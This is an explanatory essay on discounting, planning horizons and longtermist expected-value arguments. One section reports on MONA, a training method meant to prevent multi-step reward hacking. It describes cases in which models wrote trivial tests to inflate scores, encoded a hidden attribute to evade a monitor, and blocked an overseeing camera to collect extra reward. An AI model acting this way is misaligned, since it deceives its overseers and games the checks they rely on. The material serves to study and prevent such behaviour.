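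Suppose every step of an attempt adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the final score, and one choice raises that score by 1. A developer needs about 80 attempts with each option to detect the effect at two standard errors if an attempt has 10 steps, and about 8,000 if it has 1,000. If rewards arrive at every step and the developer discounts them at γ = 0.99, noise from later steps counts for less, and about 400 attempts with each option are enough. But discounting helps only if the benefit comes soon after the choice. A benefit that arrives 500 steps later would keep less than 1% of its weight, and the agent would probably never learn about it.

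Developers can instead reward individual steps, such as each correct line of a calculation. The agent then learns much faster, but somebody has to know which steps are good before seeing the final result.

### When a model feeds on its own forecasts

An agent planning many steps ahead usually predicts the next state, treats that prediction as fact, and predicts again. Errors can accumulate, which may partly explain why the weather model Pangu-Weather lost skill sooner with one-hour steps than with 24-hour steps.

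The agent may also underestimate how uncertain its forecasts have become. For example, a model might forecast a random walk 16 steps at a time, where each step has a standard deviation of 1. It correctly estimates a typical error of 4 at step 16. To forecast further, it treats its own central forecast as an observed value and forecasts another 16 steps from there. If it repeats this until step 64, it will still estimate a typical error of 4, but the true figure is 8, so its 80% range will contain the outcome only 48% of the time.

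In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) found this kind of overconfidence in models that people use for real forecasts. They tested five general-purpose models for time series (sequences of measurements such as daily crime counts or blood glucose readings). At short range, the models were mostly well calibrated, and better calibrated than two older methods. To forecast further than they could in one pass, three of the models had to use their own predictions as input, and all three became consistently overconfident.

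The size of the problem depended on how the model carried its uncertainty forward. One method starts a separate forecast from each of several points in the predicted range. When Adler and colleagues limited the models to 16 or 32 steps per pass, this method often produced ranges that, on average, contained the outcome over 15 percentage points less often than they should have. Following many randomly sampled futures worked better, though it can take more computing. The two models that could forecast the whole period directly tended to be even better calibrated, with no significant over- or underconfidence.

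Lowering the discount factor γ gives step 64 less weight in the agent's plan, but the forecast for that step is still overconfident. If a rare outcome at that step would be disastrous, the forecast range may be too narrow to include it. A model that predicts further in one pass, or tracks many possible futures, addresses the overconfidence itself.

### Looking far ahead and committing to little

An agent can make a long plan without following it to the end. Engineers often program controllers to plan many steps ahead, carry out only the first few, observe what happened and then make a new plan. Similarly, a navigation app calculates the whole route but changes it after a road closes.

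Suppose a route has 30 sections, and each has a 2% chance of being closed when the vehicle arrives. A vehicle that can only follow its original route has a 55% chance of reaching its destination. If it can plan again at each closure, and each detour adds five sections, it always arrives and travels about 33 sections on average (ignoring closures on the detours). Replanning makes mistakes much less harmful, even though it doesn't improve the vehicle's forecast of the whole route.

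Cutting the planning horizon to five sections would be a poor substitute, because the vehicle might enter a valley whose only exit is 20 sections away and closed for the winter. With even a rough long-range plan, it would have avoided the valley, since a distant forecast can be too unreliable to settle the details of a route but still good enough to rule out some turns.

Replanning does not remove the trade-off that Jiang and colleagues found. Their rover made a new plan before every move, and a moderate depth was still best, because deeper searches spread the same number of simulations over more possibilities. Replanning also can't help after an irreversible mistake. If a bridge collapses just after an agent crosses it, the agent can't return, however often it updates its plan.

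### Costs beyond the horizon

All of this concerns the planning γ. Lowering the evaluation γ as well changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose an agent manages a fishery and can either catch the whole stock now for 20 units or catch 1 unit a year forever. The lasting catch is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 units at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. With γ below 0.95, the agent catches the whole stock, and better forecasts later cannot bring the fish back. This example involves no uncertainty about the future, and any risk that the stock will collapse anyway would belong in the agent's model, not in γ.

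Costs that arrive late create a similar problem. Suppose an agent running a factory can save 1 unit at each step by skipping maintenance, but each skip leads to a repair costing 50 units 500 steps later. At γ = 0.99, that repair counts as 50 × 0.99^500, or about 0.33 units, so the agent skips the maintenance every time. Its record looks excellent for 500 steps. After that, it saves 1 unit and pays 50 at every step, but it keeps skipping maintenance because the repairs now due result from past choices, and the ones it is causing are again 500 steps away. The agent would do the maintenance only if γ were above about 0.992, which is in the range where the hopping robot's training broke down.

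One alternative is to judge the agent by its average reward per step over the long run. Emptying the sea then scores zero, the lasting catch scores 1, and skipping maintenance scores −49. But an average over unlimited time is unaffected by anything that happens only once. A policy that wastes the first thousand years and then catches 1 unit a year has the same long-run average as one that starts today.

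Blackwell optimality is a stricter standard that avoids this. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, the best policy stops changing once γ rises above some threshold below 1. Lefebvre and Durand call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor, after a result David Blackwell published in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ above the threshold, which is 0.95 in the fishery. The policy that wastes a thousand years is not Blackwell optimal, because starting today gives a higher total at every γ below 1.

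Neither standard makes planning easier. Designers rarely know the threshold, and Tessler and Mannor point out that finding it and training at such a high γ is not simple. They suggest leaving the planner short-sighted and changing its rewards. In the fishery, a fine of more than 10 units for emptying the sea would lead an agent with γ = 0.9 to preserve the stock. Tessler and Mannor proved that suitable rewards exist for any γ above zero when a task has a fixed length, and they built a program that learns such rewards from the agent's past attempts. The program improved the hopping robot's total reward at values of γ up to 0.99. But it needs data on long-run totals, so it can't help with losses that take longer to appear than any attempt has lasted.

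### Short horizons as a safety measure

Another argument for short horizons would hold even if the agent could foresee everything. An agent trained only for immediate results gains nothing from preparing for later ones, for example by misleading its supervisors today to score better next week. Barak and Edelman recommended short-term AI partly for this kind of reason. They also doubted that long-term AI would outcompete people who use short-term AI.

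A team at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. It mainly targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one, because human supervisors may not recognise such a plan even as they watch the agent carry it out.

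Under MONA, training reinforces each action only for the reward it brings at that step, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. This alone would often produce a useless agent, so an overseer adds a reward for how much the action seems likely to help later, judged without seeing the outcome. The agent can learn to take steps that help only much later, as long as the overseer can recognize their value in advance. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in a blog post about the method that the aim is an agent whose long-term plans follow strategies humans can predict.

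In the team's first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Suppose that very easy tests and thorough ones both earn 0.9 for being correct, but the program earns 1.0 against the easy tests and 0.6 against the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so easy tests bring a total of 1.9 and thorough tests 1.5, and the model learns to write easy ones. MONA counts only the 0.9 when it trains the test-writing step, so it favors neither kind. In the experiment, ordinary training led to trivial tests and bad programs with high scores. The model trained with MONA had lower scores, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

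In another test, the model had to remove the applicant's nationality from each loan application, then accept or reject the application based on its rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances as a very low debt ratio for a Welsh applicant and as "very little disposable income" for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its decisions became much worse. The swap did not affect the model trained with MONA, which had scored about as well as possible without nationality information.

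The third test was a simple grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. The researchers calculated the best policy exactly instead of training a model. With a short horizon the agent pushed in one box, and with a longer one it blocked the camera. The agent cheated because it could see far enough ahead to profit from cheating, so better foresight would not have prevented this.

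*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the team's published data for a version of this test that used a trained neural network. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while the agent trained with MONA never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

An ordinary discount factor gives much weaker protection. At γ = 0.99, a scheme that loses 1 unit of reward now and gains 10,000 units after 500 steps is still worth about 65 units, so the agent has an incentive to start it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a variant of MONA that counts the agent's rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignores any that come later. This cut-off removes the incentive to pursue rewards beyond it, however large they are, although a longer cut-off allows longer hacks.

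### Less useful, or long-sighted anyway

MONA may make agents less capable. Farquhar and colleagues mention "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it, and an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because winning is exactly what the players want. But in a business or a laboratory, a strategy that nobody understands may be either brilliant or an unnoticed hack.

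The method also moves the problem of long-range prediction from the agent to the overseer. If no human can tell which of two research projects will matter in ten years, an agent trained on human approval will not learn to choose well between them. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's judgement in the grid, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, they still found a horizon at which it did the task without cheating, but a small grid offers few ways to cheat.

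Overseers can't simply approve whatever turns out to work, because the more approval depends on results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training. In a further experiment with the loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each rewritten application. Hidden signals about nationality soon returned, because they improved those decisions. An overseer could use a prediction market instead, but traders who noticed the hidden signal might bet on a high score without telling anyone why.

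For large systems, developers would probably have to train another model to give the approval. Heath tried this in the grid. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat. It may not have learned much yet, because it had only 1,536 steps of training, compared with about a million in the original work.

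A deeper objection is that short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted agent. Language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes a reason to learn long-term hacks but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't attempt them. If developers have given the model a stable character with goals of its own, it might pursue those goals even though its training never rewarded them. An overseer can also pass on long-term goals unintentionally. For example, an overseer who approves every step that seems likely to increase profits over the next decade will train an agent to act as if it wanted those long-term profits.

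One-step hacks also remain possible. In the programming test, a model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The agent still has a reason to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. Both problems get worse as steps get longer. An overseer can carefully read a single email, but if one step is a week of independent work, the agent could carry out a whole scheme within that step.

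In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought were too weak to justify the loss of performance. They recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared ordinary training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because behaviour the monitor can't detect survives the training.

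## Whether far-future stakes outgrow the loss of predictability

An undisturbed fishery yields the same catch every year, so its total value depends only on how long it lasts. By contrast, if people settle other planets, each century could contain far more lives than the one before. But the chance that anything done today still makes a difference keeps shrinking. Whether distant effects should decide a choice then depends on whether the number of lives grows faster than that chance shrinks.

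### A grant that matters until something cancels it

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, models whether far-future stakes grow faster than predictability declines. In his example, a philanthropist can give $1 million to public health programmes in poor countries, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, or to something like pandemic research, which would very slightly lower the risk that humanity dies out.

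Tarsney starts the clock 1,000 years from now and asks how much the research grant raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists at that point. The difference lasts until the first "nullifying event", after which the world would be in the same state whichever grant the philanthropist had made. For example, a later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere to take its place. If such events arrive at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the grant is then

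p × ∫ [v_E + v_S × n(s × (t − t₀))] × e^(−rt) dt

where the integral adds up all the years from t = 0 to t = T.

| Term | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that a civilisation exists when the clock starts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| v_E | Value of that civilisation on Earth, per year | 6 billion healthy life-years |
| v_S | Value per settled star, per year | 300 million healthy life-years |
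| s | Speed at which settlement spreads | A tenth of the speed of light |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light-years of Earth | (4/3)πx³ × 0.000022 within the Milky Way |
| t₀ | Year in which settlement begins | 0 |
| T | Year in which the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ |
| r | Yearly rate of nullifying events | Left open |

He meant most of these values to be unfavourable to the research grant. To estimate p, he assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, which is two trillionths of humanity's work over that time. He therefore sets p at two trillionths of 1%, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

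The settled region is a growing sphere, so the number of stars in it increases with the cube of time. After 600 years it contains about 20 stars, which together are worth as much as the Earth. Growth slows after 1.3 million years, when settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way and stars become about 76,000 times sparser.

In a second version, the "steady state" model, nobody leaves the solar system, so the star term disappears, and civilisation ends within 500 million years. The table shows the value of the research grant as a multiple of the value of public health in each version.

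| Yearly rate r | With space settlement | Steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 0.001% | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 0.0001% | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 0.000001% | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With settlement, the research grant is better if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average. Tarsney puts that rate towards the high end of what is plausible, but he doesn't rule out higher ones. Schwitzgebel's example of a chain with a 50% chance of breaking per century corresponds to a rate of about 0.7% a year. At that rate, the grant would be worth about two-millionths as much as public health.

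In the steady state, r must be below about 0.000000012 per year, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth sooner. But the result depends heavily on his cautious inputs. If the grant reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and the future Earth supported a hundred times as much value as today's, the break-even rate would rise to 0.6% a year.

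### Why growth changes the answer

The two versions respond very differently to r. A constant benefit of one unit a year has, as before, an expected total of 1/r, while one that grows with the cube of time has an expected total of

∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴

A tenfold lower r therefore multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 10,000. The difference typically lasts ten times as long, and a civilisation that has been expanding for ten times as long produces 1,000 times as much each year. (In the results above, the rule stops working once settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way.)

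Growth also changes when the value arrives. At r = 0.01%, the average wait for a nullifying event is 10,000 years. A constant benefit yields 37% of its expected value after the first 10,000 years, while one that grows with the cube of time yields 98%. The expected yearly benefit from settlement peaks after 30,000 years, when there is a 5% chance that the grant still makes any difference. Most of the grant's expected value therefore comes from futures in which its effect lasts unusually long.

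Even if the stakes grow as any power of t, the exponential loss of predictability, e^(−rt), eventually outpaces that growth. At r = 0.001%, 99% of the expected value arrives within about a million years. Tarsney concludes that there is some reason to be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

### Averaging over rates nobody knows

Nobody knows r, so a planner should average the weights that the possible rates imply, not the rates themselves. Suppose the planner thinks the yearly rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. A benefit 500 years away has a weight of under 0.01 at the first rate and 0.95 at the second, so the average weight is about 0.48. A steady rate of only 0.15% a year would give the same weight. Averaging the rates instead gives about 0.5% a year and a weight of 0.08, which is too low.

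The equivalent steady rate falls as the planner looks further ahead. It is 0.39% over the first century and 0.08% over the first thousand years, and it approaches 0.01%, the lower of the two possible rates. The economist Martin Weitzman is well known for this result, which governments have used to justify lower discount rates for the distant future. Tarsney explains that if 500 years pass without a nullifying event, that is evidence that the rate is low, and a planner who started with even odds on the two rates should then be 99% sure that it is 0.01%.

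With settlement, the philanthropist's choice depends on whether we average the two possible rates or the research grant's value under each. At the average rate, the grant would be worth about three-millionths as much as public health. Averaging its value over the two rates makes it worth 1.7 times as much as public health, and nearly all of that value comes from the lower rate.

Tarsney then asks how little confidence in a good future would be enough. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below one in a thousand. He thinks the same about the chance that, if settlement happens, the rate is 0.0001% or lower. Multiplying the two gives a one-in-a-million chance of a future in which the grant is at least 47 million times as good as public health. That chance alone makes the grant at least 47 times as good on average.

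To avoid this conclusion, a sceptic must assign probabilities that fall very quickly as r falls. In the steady state, a rate ten times lower must be more than ten times less likely, or the lowest rates will dominate the average. With cubic growth, it must be more than 10,000 times less likely. Thorstad's argument from rapid diminution, that the chance of an effect may fall faster than its size grows, is therefore much harder to sustain if humanity is going to expand.

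### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Tarsney is uneasy about why the research grant comes out ahead. The grant has a 2-in-10¹⁴ chance of making the difference between survival and extinction, and much of its value depends on a future that may have only a one-in-a-million chance. Multiplied together, these give 2 in 10²⁰. Many people doubt that anyone should give up 10,000 years of healthy life for odds like that. Philosophers call a willingness to do so "fanaticism", but they haven't agreed on a rule that ignores small probabilities without creating serious problems of its own.

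The chance of making a difference is small partly because the grant is small, as with one vote in a national election. If thousands of donors each gave $1 million, their combined chance would be thousands of times larger. But pooling their money would not make rapid settlement or a very low r more likely, so someone who objects to relying on improbable futures would have the same objection to a billion-dollar programme.

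Tarsney's value for p may also be much too low. He cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies a p of about one in ten million. Tarsney suggests that if a donor also thinks settlement and a low r are likely, the result may depend on probabilities of around 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He considers this choice a borderline case under his proposed theory of when people may ignore small probabilities.

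In a 2022 critique, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that Tarsney includes extremely good futures but leaves out equally bad ones. In his most optimistic scenario, Dyson spheres (structures that capture a star's energy) power computers that simulate 10²⁵ happy lives per star. Even if settlement had only a one-in-a-million chance of leading to this, the grant would be over a thousand times as valuable as public health. But the same computers could simulate miserable lives, and if that were as likely, the two possibilities would cancel out. Friedman and colleagues think the good futures probably outweigh the bad, but they think Tarsney should have argued for this. A real chance of bad futures would also be a reason to work on preventing them.

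They also question the thousand years that pass before Tarsney starts to measure how quickly effects fade. Suppose a grant reduces this century's risk of extinction by one in ten million. If humanity then faces an extinction risk of 0.01% a year for the next nine centuries, it has a 91% chance of surviving them, and p is almost one in ten million. At 1% a year, the chance is about 0.01%, and p falls to about one in 85 billion. A sceptic who thinks effects fade quickly would expect much of the fading to happen during those thousand years.

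Friedman and colleagues add that nothing in the model is specific to prediction. Tarsney accepts that r could describe a lack of either power over the future or knowledge of it. He thinks ignorance is the real obstacle, because an ordinary person who knew the chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it.

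Doubt about whether the grant will help or backfire lowers p. If the grant has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, p is a tenth of what it would be if the grant were sure to help. With settlement, this lowers the break-even rate only from 0.0135% to about 0.0076% a year. As with the training programme, the expected benefit falls to zero only if help and harm are equally likely.

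### Why a dangerous world may be worth less effort to save

A high risk of extinction sounds like a strong reason to work on reducing it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that it is often the opposite. Let R be the risk of extinction per century, and suppose every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − R)/R

which is four centuries' worth at R = 20% and 999 at R = 0.1%. Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a tenth. At 20%, the risk falls by two percentage points, and surviving this century is worth five centuries in all, so the gain is a tenth of a century. At 2%, the risk falls by 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

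The level of risk matters more when value grows over time. If the value of each century increases with the cube of its number, the same 10% cut in risk is worth about 60 centuries like the present one at R = 20%, and about 73,500 at R = 2%. A claim that the danger is very high is therefore a reason to expect less from averting it, unless the danger will soon pass.

The economics paper *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds a similar effect in how much societies invest. Extinction risk makes people less willing to pay for distant benefits, including preventing extinction. The paper treats this as a cause of persistent underinvestment and recommends binding weapons treaties and international coordination on AI safety. Under Thorstad's simple model, some of that reluctance would be reasonable.

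Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to published estimates. One mistake is to assume that a small cut in the total risk over a very long period is easy to achieve. Bostrom has written that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, assuming humanity could otherwise last another billion years. But even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires keeping the risk below about two in a million per century for ten million centuries, which today's generation can't do.

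Another mistake is to ignore other causes of extinction. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by a relative 1%. Under one of their three methods for estimating that risk, each year of life saved would cost $18 to $50. Thorstad redoes the calculation assuming that the total extinction risk is 20% per century and that the spending lowers the risk only in the present century. The cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. With a total risk of 1% per century, it is still at least $1,800.

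The third mistake Thorstad identifies is assuming that future people will fill whatever space is available. MacAskill pictures as many as 50 quadrillion people still to come. But birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, and the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Religious or other groups with large families could reverse the decline, but their birth rates are falling too.

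Thorstad also reruns Tarsney's model with slower settlement, assuming that colonists take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next star, five light-years away. This slows their spread from 10% of the speed of light to 0.5% and lowers the break-even rate to just over 0.000014 a year. At the old break-even rate of 0.000135, public health would be about 4,700 times as good as the research grant (Thorstad's figure of 500 seems to be a slip). He notes that digital minds might spread much faster than people if someone programmed them to value expansion.

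### Whether the danger will pass

Many people who think the risk is high today also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations become dangerous to themselves when they develop powerful technology, and safe again if they learn to control it. Thornley points out in a *Summary* of Tarsney's paper that the model allows for this, because the constant rate applies only after the first thousand years.

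*High risk, low reward* gives a formula for such a "time of perils". If the risk is R for N centuries and then drops permanently, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − R)^N] + f × R × (1 − R)^(N−1) × V_safe

where V_safe is the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. With R at 20%, a 10% cut is worth the following number of centuries.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries |
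|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 3 |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad gives the example of a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only this weekend, they should do almost anything to survive it, because a long life may follow. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have left.

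Thorstad examines several reasons to expect a large and lasting fall in risk, and finds none convincing. Humanity may become wiser, but modest gains in patience or cooperation would not make it thousands of times safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that as societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the risk. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it.

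Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates this century's existential risk at one in ten thousand from all natural causes and one in six from all causes. A small colony on Mars would probably not be much of an obstacle to an AI system able to take over the Earth. Settlements many light-years apart might be safer, but they would come too late to make the dangerous period short.

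*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog post, replies that the stakes can be enormous even if the time of perils is unlikely. Thorstad's calculations remove those stakes only if the chance of getting the risk down to almost zero is itself almost zero, which the post describes as very hard to justify. If there is a 1% chance that two dangerous centuries will be followed by a risk of one in a million per century, a 10% cut in today's risk is worth at least 160 centuries, even if the other 99% adds nothing. As in Weitzman's effect, the safest possibility dominates the average.

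The reply is strong against anyone who rejects the time of perils only because the arguments for it are inconclusive, since an inconclusive argument can easily justify a 1% chance. But there is no record of how often civilisations become a hundred thousand times safer, so the choice between 1% and one in a billion depends almost entirely on judgement. In this example, a chance of one in a billion would make the safe future irrelevant.

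### What AI could make permanent

Thorstad deliberately leaves aside one way the time of perils could end, in which advanced AI manages the other risks. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a civilisation with well-aligned superintelligent AI would probably face fewer extinction events. If so, r depends partly on how AI development goes, and work on AI safety could be valuable even if AI itself were unlikely to kill anyone.

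AI could also make institutions and values last longer. Tarsney expects r to be higher for these than for human survival, because later generations can undo a reform that passed or adopt one that failed. The effects of the narrowly decided American referendums faded by about 0.9% a year, nearly 70 times the break-even rate with settlement.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all the work humans can) would make it possible to build much more stable institutions. Laws and values change partly because their supporters die and successors interpret them differently. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its founding goals and of the systems that interpret them, so the same "judge" could rule on a new case a million years later. If the institution also had enough power to prevent rebellion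 and invasion, it might last for millions of years or more. The paper treats whether such an institution is likely, or would be good, as separate questions.

Copying shows how r could fall so far. Suppose an archive has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by accident. If an institution keeps three copies of the archive and replaces any lost copy at the end of the year, it loses everything only if all three are destroyed in the same year, which has a one-in-a-million chance if the losses are independent. But a war or a shared software fault could destroy all three at once, and even a 0.1% yearly chance of that would make the two extra copies much less useful.

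Forethought disputes the view that only extinction would have lasting effects. If that view were right, anyone concerned with the distant future could largely ignore how good it will be if humanity survives. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of Forethought's argument, MacAskill lists several developments that could give other choices lasting effects too, including institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, the first immortal beings and the settlement of space. He thinks such developments are fairly likely within our lifetimes. He isn't very confident that they will happen, but considers them likely enough to make steering them very valuable.

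Even a small chance of a very long-lasting effect can make far-future stakes outgrow the loss of predictability. Suppose a reform has a 2% chance of being reversed each year, so it lasts 50 years on average. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that in 20 years an AI-run institution will freeze whatever laws are then in force, cutting the risk of reversal to 0.001% a year. The reform has a 67% chance of surviving until the freeze, after which it would last another 100,000 years on average. The possibility of a freeze therefore adds about 670 years to the reform's expected life. It adds much less value if the institution's founders would have adopted the reform anyway, and none if the reform is as likely to be bad for later generations as good.

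The concrete proposals are still tentative. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes its suggested actions as potential ones that nobody has examined deeply. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an online response, finds the overall argument surprisingly robust. It accepts that many of the actions may have no effect, but expects them to do good on average if this century fixes part of the future in place.

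Lock-in would also address what Thorstad calls an intergenerational coordination problem. If one generation takes a one-in-ten risk of extinction, the next 100,000 would have to take none to bring the average down to one in a million. A permanent AI institution could monitor and punish later generations, which no generation can do to its own successors. But it would bind people who had no say in setting it up, and they might be unable to correct any mistakes its founders made.

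Many longtermists consider AI the largest existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that doubts about the case for that risk therefore weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty or climate change relatively more attractive. This is consistent with Thorstad's finding that a lower risk makes the future more worth saving, because in his simple model the value of reducing AI risk by a given fraction depends on AI's share of the total risk. If AI accounts for 10 percentage points of a 16% risk, its share is 63%. If the true figure is 1 point and the other risks are unchanged, its share is 14%, and the same proportional cut is worth less than a quarter as much.

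### What a strategist would have to believe

The choice between the philanthropist's two grants depends as much on what $1 million can achieve as on how long the effect lasts. The table gives the highest yearly rate of nullifying events at which the research grant is still better, using Tarsney's other values.

| Increase in the chance of survival from $1 million | No settlement | Slow settlement | Fast settlement |
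|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10¹⁴ (Tarsney's estimate) | 0.0000012% | 0.0014% | 0.0135% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.006% | 0.014% | 0.115% |
| 1 in 10 million (from Todd's estimate) | 6% | 6% | 6% |

In the bottom row, space settlement hardly matters, and the philanthropist might not need to consider future generations at all. If seven billion people each have 40 healthy years left, imminent extinction would deprive them of 280 billion years of life, 28 million times what the public health grant provides. A strategist who believes that $1 million can reduce the risk of extinction in the next few years by more than one in 28 million should therefore prefer the research grant, even if only the present generation counts. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI safety is about one in 100 million, which is not quite enough without counting future generations.

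A strategist who accepts Tarsney's much lower estimate has to rely on the distant future. To prefer public health on expected value alone, she must be very confident that the future will not be both vast and stable. For instance, she must put the chance of a future with fast settlement and a rate of 0.0001% a year below one in 47 million. Few people could defend so much confidence about events thousands of years away. She has better reasons to choose public health if she refuses to act on such tiny probabilities, can't tell whether the grant would make extinction more or less likely, or thinks a vast future is about as likely to be bad as good.

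Spending resources to improve values or institutions requires further beliefs. The strategist must think that something, perhaps AI, will make values or institutions last far longer than they have in the past, and that her reform will survive until that happens. She must also be able to predict which values would make later generations better off, and nobody has yet had the chance to test such a prediction.
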